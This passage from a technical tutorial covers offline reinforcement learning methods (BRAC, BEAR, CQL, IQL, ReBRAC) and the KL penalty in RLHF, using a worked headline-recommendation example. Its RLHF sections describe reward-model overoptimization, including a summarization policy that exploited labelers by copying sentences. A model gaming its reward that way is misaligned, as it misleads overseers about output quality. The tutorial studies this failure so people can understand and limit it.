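where r is the recorded reward and s′ the state that followed. Using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping. On the headline page the maximum is C's estimate of 1.0, so the target for passing a visitor on is 0.9. The learner therefore passes everyone on, shows C and earns 0.09, although the quiz would have earned 0.65. More records from the front page wouldn't help, because the error comes from the headline page. A bandit learner fits its estimates to recorded rewards only, so its mistake about C stays on the headline page.

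The same thing can happen if C never appears in the log. The target uses a value for every action available in s′, but the log has no data to correct the value of an action that the behavior policy never took. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning on a fixed data set converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, in which a missing action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate. If C's estimate starts at 1, it stays at 1. A neural network would instead extrapolate a value for C from other headlines, and no data would correct it.

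Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call the resulting mistakes bootstrapping error. Let ζ_k(s, a) be the total error after k rounds of training, and δ_k(s, a) the new error from fitting the latest targets. Then

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max_{a′} E_{s′}[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)].

If each round adds an error of at most δ, the bound approaches δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ for γ = 0.9 and 100δ for the common choice γ = 0.99.

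Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot. One agent learned by acting, while a second used the same algorithm on the same growing set of records but never acted. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. The first agent could correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and recording the result.

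More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on records from an expert policy and found that it earned negative returns while its estimated values were large and positive. A larger data set didn't change this. The same kind of algorithm often did well on data from a random policy, which tries every action, even though such data contains little good behavior. This suggests that the cause was the actions missing from the expert data.

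States missing from the data cause less trouble during training than missing actions do. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the training targets use only states from the data, though they may use actions that are not in it.

### Two places for the penalty

With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, finding the maximum over a′ is usually impractical. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is a policy trained to choose actions with high estimated Q. The critic's targets then use an action a′ drawn from the actor.

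Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC) to compare earlier methods within one framework. Let π_b be the behavior policy and D a divergence between action distributions. The actor maximizes

E_s { E_{a∼π}[Q(s, a)] − β D(π(·|s), π_b(·|s)) },

and the critic minimizes the squared difference between Q(s, a) and

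r + γ [ Q̄(s′, a′) − β D(π(·|s′), π_b(·|s′)) ], with a′ ∼ π(·|s′),

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Wu and colleagues call the version with both penalties a value penalty. In the version they call policy regularization, β is zero in the critic's target and positive only in the actor's objective. If the behavior policy is unknown, the designer can estimate it from the logged actions, as London and Sandler did.

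The two versions can lead to different decisions on the front page. With reverse KL and β = 0.1, the regularized policy on the headline page shows A, B and C with probabilities 0.07, 0.55 and 0.38. Its estimated value is 0.79 and its true value is 0.45. Under policy regularization, passing a visitor on has a target of 0.72, so the learner still ranks it above the quiz. The divergence on the headline page is 1.59, so the value penalty subtracts 0.16 before discounting. This lowers the target to 0.57, and the learner correctly ranks the quiz higher. With β = 1, both versions give a target of about 0.46 and rank the quiz higher.

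The value penalty lowers the value of states where the policy would have to depart from the data, whether or not departing is a mistake. With β = 0.1, it would subtract 0.12 from the value of always showing B, even though the log gives a good estimate of B.

### Constraining the support

A KL penalty compares probabilities, so it penalizes a policy for making a rare action common. Some researchers consider this too strict and argue that the learner only needs to avoid actions for which it has no data. The support of a policy is the set of actions it takes with positive probability. A support constraint keeps the learned policy within the support of the behavior policy but lets it distribute probability freely there. A density constraint also limits how far the probabilities can move.

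Fujimoto and colleagues began with a version of Q-learning that takes the maximum only over actions recorded in state s′. If the environment is deterministic and the data are recorded as trajectories, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy is at least as good as the behavior policy from any recorded state. These guarantees depend on determinism. In the headline log, the rule permits C because C appears once, so the random click still misleads the learner.

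Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), designed for continuous actions, trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. It draws n candidate actions from the model, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. With n = 1 and no adjustment, BCQ is behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy the logged actions. With many candidates and large adjustments, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

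Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ in effect constrains the distribution of actions, and the headline example supports them. With ten candidates, a perfect model of the behavior policy and no adjustment, BCQ shows C whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 10 percent of the time, and shows B 88 percent of the time, for a true value of 0.63. Drawing n candidates can raise an action's probability at most n-fold, so C would remain rare even if it were the best headline.

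Their own method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), is designed to find policies that never take an action whose behavior probability is below a threshold ε. In the original headline log, ε = 0.05 rules out C and lets the learner show B every time, for a value of 0.7. With the KL penalty at β = 1, the value was only 0.50.

The difference is larger when the best action is rare. Suppose the log has 100,000 visits, C appears in about 1,000 of them, and its true click rate is 0.9. With ε = 0.005, a support constraint lets the learner show C every time and earn 0.9. The KL penalty with β = 1 raises C's probability only from 0.01 to 0.015, and the resulting policy earns 0.51. β would have to be below 0.06 for the policy to show C half the time. However, ε = 0.005 would also admit C in the 100-visit log, where its estimated click rate is based on one click, so the protection from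 a support constraint depends on the threshold.

Kumar and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the optimum. One term grows with the distance between the allowed policies and the data, and the other grows with the reward lost if the best policy is not allowed. Allowing more policies increases the first term and reduces the second. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the first by 9,900 and the second by 100, so even small fitting errors can justify a constraint that gives up some reward.

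BEAR can't apply its threshold exactly, because the behavior policy is unknown and the actions are continuous. It instead limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be computed from samples alone. With only a few samples, MMD depends mostly on where actions occur and less on how often they occur. In tests on data from partly trained policies, Kumar and colleagues found that MMD worked better than KL, even after they tuned the KL constraint by hand.

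### BRAC's comparison

Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion. For each of four simulated robots, they partly trained a policy, then added different kinds of noise to produce five data sets of a million transitions each. For every variant and robot, they searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the setting with the best average return in the real simulator.

With this tuning, they found no consistent difference between KL, MMD and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They warn that reusing MMD's settings for KL would have made KL look worse, so different tuning may explain the disagreement with the BEAR results. They also found that BEAR's adaptive penalty weight kept rising because the policy almost never met the MMD limit. A fixed weight did slightly better, so BEAR had apparently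 worked more like a large fixed penalty than a true support constraint.

The value penalty usually did slightly better than policy regularization, but its results depended somewhat more on the settings. A KL value penalty also clearly beat BCQ, while an algorithm with no constraint worked for only one of the four robots. These comparisons show what each variant can achieve if the designer can test policies in the simulator, which a purely offline learner cannot do.

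Wu and colleagues suspect that support constraints showed no advantage because the noise in their data varied the states more than the actions within one state. They expect the distinction to matter more in contextual bandits. The rare-headline example is one, and its log contains a good but uncommon action many times in the same context.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy unconstrained and changes the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues add a term that lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution μ and raises those of logged actions:

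β { E_{a∼μ}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼π_b}[Q(s, a)] } + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

The second expectation is over the data, so the squared error pulls Q back toward its target only for logged actions, an effect Levine and colleagues describe as anchoring. The first term can therefore push down the values of unseen actions freely.

In a one-step problem with a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

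Q(a) = r̂(a) − β [μ(a)/π_b(a) − 1],

where r̂(a) is the average recorded reward. If μ is the learned policy π, its estimated value falls by

β Σ_a π(a) [π(a)/π_b(a) − 1].

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the sum is the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies. CQL therefore also penalizes distance from the behavior policy, but through the critic.

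For a policy that always takes one action, the χ² divergence is the coverage ratio minus 1. It is 99 for always showing C and 2.4 for always showing B. With β = 0.01, the penalty lowers C's estimated value from 1.0 to 0.01 and B's only from 0.70 to 0.68. The reverse KL values are 4.6 and 1.2, so χ² separates the two headlines much more than reverse KL does.

In a sequential problem, the reduction accumulates over future states. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough β keeps the policy's estimated value from exceeding its true value. The required β shrinks as the number of records grows. The guarantee applies to the policy's average value in a state, not to the value of each action. The one-step formula adds β to the value of any action that μ never takes, so CQL can overestimate actions that the learned policy avoids.

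The practical version of *Conservative Q-Learning* chooses μ to favor actions with high current Q-values, since an optimizer would exploit those actions. The paper reported returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) describes such value penalties as usually less strict than policy constraints and notes that designers often combine the two.

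### Learning only from logged actions

Another approach never uses unseen actions in the targets. The simplest version sets a′ to the logged next action, which gives the value of the behavior policy, and then improves the policy once. This is safe but can be shortsighted. If the quiz earned only 0.5, the website should pass visitors on and show B, for a discounted value of 0.63. But the behavior policy's estimated value on the headline page is only 0.49, so the target for passing visitors on would be 0.44, and the learner would choose the quiz. Good behavior may require combining the start of one recorded visit with the end of another, which researchers call stitching.

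Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed implicit Q-learning (IQL) to allow stitching without evaluating unseen actions. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions with the asymmetric loss

|τ − 1{u < 0}| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The best V(s) is the τ-expectile of the Q-values for actions that the behavior policy takes. At τ = 0.5, this is the average Q-value, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest Q-value among those actions. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γV(s′), so value training does not use a policy.

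For the headline page, τ = 0.9 gives V = 0.65, and the target for passing visitors on is 0.58. The learner correctly chooses a quiz worth 0.65 and rejects one worth 0.5. C is rare, so it barely affects V. With τ = 0.99, V rises to 0.74 and the target to 0.67, so C's lucky click again leads the learner to reject the quiz worth 0.65. IQL avoids guesses about unseen actions, but it can still overvalue an action with a few lucky records. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting τ too high lowered IQL's total return by 16.2 percent.

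Kostrikov and colleagues fit V separately from Q for a related reason. If they applied the asymmetric loss directly to r + γQ(s′, a′), a high target might reflect a good action or a lucky transition to a good state. They instead fit Q with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the transitions, and use the asymmetric loss only to fit V.

IQL gets its policy from advantage-weighted regression, which maximizes

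E { exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/β] log π(a|s) }

over the logged actions. Q − V is the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of the state. This is behavior cloning with more weight on better actions, much like the weighted imitation of Ma and colleagues in bandit learning. V(s) is the same for every action in a state and cancels, so the solution is the exponentially tilted policy that maximizes the reverse-KL objective, with Q(s, a) in place of the reward. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this in describing AWAC, a method that fits the same distribution. The constraint is implicit, since no divergence appears in the loss. In IQL, β affects only the final policy, whereas in BRAC the regularized policy also supplies the actions for the critic's targets.

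### Imitation terms

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu proposed in 2021, adds behavior cloning to an ordinary actor-critic algorithm called TD3. For an actor that outputs a single action π(s), it maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) − β (π(s) − a)²

over logged pairs (s, a). Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a KL penalty if the policies are Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ. The divergence between two such policies is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², in either direction.

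The squared error can push the actor toward a bad action when the data contain several good ones for the same situation. If half the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the penalty is smallest for driving straight into it.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) extended TD3+BC into ReBRAC in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They added a squared penalty, with its own weight, to the critic's target, and used a deeper network and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic. On some tasks they also changed the batch size or the discount factor. They tested ReBRAC on three groups of tasks from D4RL, a collection of offline data sets. The tasks involve simulated walking, guiding a four-legged robot through a maze, and controlling a robotic hand. Scores are normalized so that 0 corresponds to a random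 policy and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Main constraint | Walking | Maze | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Imitation term for the actor | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| IQL | Training on logged actions | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| CQL | Lower values for unseen actions | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| ReBRAC | Imitation terms for actor and critic | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

Tarasov and colleagues retuned TD3+BC and IQL but took CQL's scores from other papers, so the comparison with CQL is less even. TD3+BC falls furthest behind in the maze, which requires stitching. They removed ReBRAC's features one at a time to find out why it did better.

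| Version | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| Same weight for actor and critic | 71.6 |
| No critic penalty | 71.5 |
| No additional layer | 61.9 |
| No layer normalization | 38.0 |
| No actor penalty | 11.4 |

The actor penalty mattered most. The critic penalty made almost no difference, which fits BRAC's finding that it gives a small advantage at most. One reason may be that the actor supplies the actions in the critic's targets, so keeping the actor near the data already keeps most unfamiliar actions out of those targets.

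The result for layer normalization shows that the penalty isn't the only protection against bootstrapping error. Tarasov and colleagues cite evidence that normalization stops the critic from assigning extreme values far from the data. Tuning β also doesn't fully explain the improvement over TD3+BC, since TD3+BC scored 58.3 after retuning. These results are from 2023, and the averages over four training runs are too coarse to rank versions that differ by less than a point.

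### The cost of a poor behavior policy

A penalty toward the behavior policy gives the learner a safe starting point. Copying the behavior policy incurs no penalty, so the exact solution of the actor's objective has an average Q-value at least as high as the behavior policy's. If the Q-values are accurate, the new policy is at least as good as the behavior policy. But if the behavior policy is poor, acting well incurs a large penalty.

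Hu and colleagues measured this effect on four D4RL data sets. They took the best, middle and worst 5 percent of trajectories from each data set and trained a reference policy to imitate each group. They then ran TD3 on the full data set with a penalty toward one of the three references. The learned policy always matched or outperformed its reference, but a penalty toward the best reference always led to better results than one toward the worst. Since the value learning used the same data each time, the difference came from the reference. This led them to replace the behavior policy with improved policies during training.

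The other constraints can have a similar drawback. On medium-quality data, Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ often did about as well as behavior cloning. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, a strict density constraint makes the learned policy act almost at random too, even when the data would suffice to find a good one. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CQL's performance on a mix of random and expert data fell as the random share rose. The expert share shrank at the same time, so conservatism may not explain the whole decline.

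*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists controlling distributional shift without inheriting the behavior policy's faults among the field's main challenges. It uses diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, for both the behavior policy and the learned policy. These models can represent the drivers who steer left and those who steer right as separate groups, which a single Gaussian can't.

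The form of the regularizer also appears to matter more in recent work than it did in BRAC's tests. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) trained the same kind of critic with three regularizers: ReBRAC's imitation terms, an imitation term based on a flow model (which transforms noise into actions), and Flow Anchoring, which the paper introduces. Flow Anchoring gave the best returns and was the most efficient. All three were tested with the paper's own critic design, so the ranking may not hold for other critics.

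*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise keeps the standard critic and changes only the behavioral regularizer. More flexible policies still face the basic tradeoff. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) reports that even in a simple example, a large penalty weight makes the policy too conservative and a small one lets it choose actions outside the data. It also reports that the best weight depends on the task and its reward scale.

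## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy close to a reference model, in the hope that the reward model scores responses of that kind correctly. The policy writes new responses throughout training, but this doesn't correct the reward model's errors, because developers fitted the reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons. Offline learning has a similar problem, since a learner that has only recorded data can't try an action to check its estimated value.

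### The training loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described the loop that later work follows. They began with a pretrained language model, used it as both the initial policy and the reference, and asked people to pick the best of four responses to each prompt. After fitting a reward model r to these choices, they repeated four steps:

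1. Draw a prompt x and let the current policy π write a response y.
2. Score the response with the reward model, which gives r(x, y).
3. Subtract β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].
4. Update π so that responses with a high penalized reward become more probable.

The average log ratio over responses from π is the reverse KL, so the average penalized reward is the reverse-KL objective J. The log ratio of one sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, so there is no need to sum over all possible responses. In Lambert's example code, the estimate takes one extra pass of the response through the reference model.

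Suppose a language model writes the website's headlines, the reward model scores headlines A, B and C at their estimated click rates of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and the logging policy is the reference. Partway through training with β = 0.1, the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. If it writes C, the log ratio is log(0.20/0.01) = 3.0 and the penalized reward is 1.0 − 0.30 = 0.70. The penalized reward is 0.67 for B and 0.46 for A, which is slightly above A's score because the policy writes A less often than the reference does. The average under the policy is 0.59, so the update raises the probabilities of B and C, which are above average, and lowers A's. At the optimum, all three headlines have the same penalized reward, 0.64, and no further change in their probabilities raises the average.

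The update usually relies on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each step. PPO weights each sampled token by the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the recent policy that generated it, and clips that ratio to a narrow range around 1. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this clipping from the KL penalty. Clipping keeps each update small and stable, but many small updates can still carry the policy far from where it started, and the KL penalty restrains that total distance.

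### Penalties for single tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually charge each token its own term and add the reward model's score at the end of the response. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), standard implementations fold these terms into the reward for each step and don't add a separate loss term.

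If headline C consists of two tokens, the policy might give them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, while the reference gives each 0.1. The log ratios are 1.6 and 1.4, which add up to the 3.0 above. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.16 for the first token and 0.14 for the second, after which the policy receives the score of 1.0. The log ratio for a single token is negative when the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference does. But its average over the policy's possible next tokens, given the text so far, is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The divergence for whole responses is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Small divergences can add up to a large one over a long response, since an average of 0.05 per token comes to 5 over 100 tokens.

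### Fresh responses and fixed rewards

The training loop is online in its actions, because the policy generates new responses, and offline in its rewards, because the reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons. In bandit learning, the main argument for staying near the logging policy was that large importance weights make the estimates noisy. That argument doesn't carry over to RLHF, which applies no importance weights to the preference data. If the policy wrote response C a thousand times and received 1.0 each time, its average score would be very precise but still 0.9 too high.

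The reward model's error in RLHF is closer to the critic's error in offline reinforcement learning, because in both cases a fitted model supplies values for actions that the data barely cover. The reward model scores the finished response directly, so its error doesn't build up through bootstrapping as the critic's does. But trying an overrated response doesn't correct the error, because the reward model gives it the same inflated score again.

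New human labels can correct the error. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on responses from the original model with one that they kept retraining on responses from the current policy. People preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the retrained reward model about two thirds of the time, although results varied considerably between training runs. For the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, retraining made no difference.

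### From music to summaries

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 to fine-tune sequence models with rewards based on music theory. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues applied the method to people's implicit preferences in dialogue, using offline reinforcement learning, which the paper's title calls by an older name, "batch" reinforcement learning. The penalty was therefore used in offline reinforcement learning before RLHF adopted it.

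With 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories with positive sentiment or vivid description. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for description. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the loop to summaries of Reddit posts. The reference was a model already trained on human-written summaries. It produced only some of the summaries that people compared, and the rest came from several other sources. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size.

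### Four purposes of the penalty

These papers and later ones give several reasons for the penalty. Splitting the logarithm shows why one term can serve more than one of them:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β E_{y∼π}[log π_ref(y|x)].

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The first term therefore rewards variety, and the second rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability.

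In the headline example, an entropy bonus alone with β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. This policy is varied, but its true value is only 0.37, compared with 0.484 for the logging policy, because nothing penalizes choosing C. With the full KL penalty, the value is 0.50. Only the second term of that penalty guards against the error in C's score.

**Errors in the reward model.** Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens outside that range by training policies with different penalty weights against an early version of their reward model, then asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the policy's summaries much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually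 the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgments. This is good evidence that moving far from the reference is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a penalty limits the damage better than stopping training early would.

A policy can also exploit errors in the reward while staying close to the reference model. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the penalized policy learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71 percent of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98 percent in those of news articles. The labelers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The penalty did little to prevent the copying because the reference model already copied some of the time.

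In the story experiments, labelers judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model therefore defined part of the task, and the penalty would have been necessary even with a perfect model of the labelers' judgments of style. In a controlled version that used a classifier of product reviews as the true reward, policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

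**Diversity.** Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward is correct. Always showing B is ideal for the website, but a language model that gives one answer to each prompt no longer expresses any uncertainty, and methods that compare several sampled answers stop working. Korbak and colleagues cite reports of repetitive, less varied text after reward maximization in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. Most of these reports don't compare otherwise identical runs with and without a penalty, so they are better evidence of the problem than of the penalty's effect on it.

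He and colleagues say that one of the KL penalty's two purposes is to preserve prior knowledge. However, the penalty compares the trained model with the reference model only on the training prompts, so it restrains behavior on other tasks only indirectly. It was apparently insufficient for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained to follow instructions. Lambert reports that its developers added next-word training on pretraining text because the model's scores on public language benchmarks had fallen.

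Lambert also describes a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that forgetting of earlier tasks closely follows the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task's prompts, with an R² of 0.96. They measured the forward KL, whereas the penalty uses the reverse. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and training on the model's own responses accounted for the whole difference. Lambert also reports that Chu and colleagues trained models on a navigation task and then changed how the directions were given. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 percent. Lambert stresses that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting even without an explicit penalty. The evidence therefore supports keeping the model near its starting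 point, but much of the benefit may come from on-policy training rather than the penalty.

### Overoptimization curves

Overoptimization means that the estimated reward keeps rising in training while the true reward falls. In the headline example, this happens as β shrinks and the policy reaches the exact solution for each value of β.

| β | KL from reference | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
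| 1 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 4.13 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

At first the policy moves mostly from A to B, which helps. Later it moves from B to C.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

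They used two ways of optimizing. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

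where a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size barely affected the KL at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-n at a much higher KL, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing optimization methods.

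Simple random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals a normally distributed gold reward X plus independent normal noise Z, selecting for a higher proxy raises the expected gold reward by Var(X)/[Var(X) + Var(Z)] times the increase in the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Noise can still cause a fall if it has heavy tails or is larger for some responses than for others, as it is for C in the headline example.

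Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL from the initial policy, penalized runs reached higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. The higher proxy scores are expected in theory, since the exponentially tilted policy has the highest proxy score of any policy at its KL, but the theory doesn't guarantee a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on PPO's settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes more broadly that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL.

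The experiment defines the gold model as the truth, so its curves can't include error from labels that differ from what the developers wanted, as with the copied summaries.

### Later findings on data and distance

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards R of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any function f and any policy π,

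E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_{π_ref}[exp(f)].

With f = t(R − μ) and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This accounts for the square root in the earlier curves, which means that doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about any others. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only like the square root of log M. If p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together give

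gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound. The bound implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If we ignore p, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles the largest useful KL.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward, and a line in log M explained 99.0 percent. The statistical test couldn't distinguish the two fits, but it favored the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses, and left policy training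 and human labels to future work. They also chose the amount of optimization using the gold reward, which a developer can't observe in practice.

Quality also rises and then falls as KL from the reference model grows in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to results from methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

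He and colleagues argue that staying near both the initial model and the recent policy becomes too restrictive as the two drift apart. They change the penalty so that a share α applies to the initial model π₀ and the rest to the recent policy π_t, which amounts to a single penalty toward a reference proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α). In a helpfulness test, a language model judge preferred their method's responses to standard PPO's 59 to 60 percent of the time. If every update were exact, repeated updates would lead to the ordinary tilted policy with weight αβ on the initial model, so a weaker overall penalty may explain part of the gain. Hu and colleagues did something similar in offline reinforcement learning when they replaced the behavior policy with improved ones.

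When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward does not come from a learned model. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization and that many recent training recipes that use them omit the KL penalty.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty in a way that doesn't depend on errors in the reward. They treat the reference model as a prior distribution over responses and exp(r(x, y)/β) as the evidence for each response. Multiplying the two and normalizing, as in Bayes' rule, gives the exponentially tilted policy π*. By the earlier derivation, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to this posterior. Fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior in this way is variational inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is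 the standard one for that method.

In the headline example with β = 1, the website could draw headlines from the logging policy and accept each with probability exp(r − 1). It would accept A 55 percent of the time, B 74 percent and C always. The shares of A, B and C among the accepted headlines would be 0.63, 0.35 and 0.016, which are exactly their probabilities under the tilted policy. The tilted policy is therefore the posterior distribution over which headline the logging policy drew, given that the website accepted it.

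On this reading, the penalty belongs in the objective even when the reward is correct, because it changes the target from a single best response to a distribution that preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded responses. The choice of target is also separate from the method of reaching it, so a developer could sample from the same posterior by filtering the reference model's responses, without reinforcement learning. For a strict rule, such as never using a curse word, the evidence can be 1 for permitted responses and 0 for the rest.

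Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds because of divergence minimization rather than reward maximization. Their evidence is that reward maximization without a KL term degenerates, whereas a method that minimizes a forward KL without reinforcement learning gets comparable results. Reward maximization without a KL term does degenerate at the optimum, but training can stop before reaching it. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, the gold score rose for some time before it fell, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have had a useful model.

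The Bayesian reading doesn't determine β. Halving β squares the likelihood term, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how strongly a reward-model score should count as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. The Bayesian reading also doesn't justify the choice of reference model, since any model that gives every response positive probability can serve as a prior.

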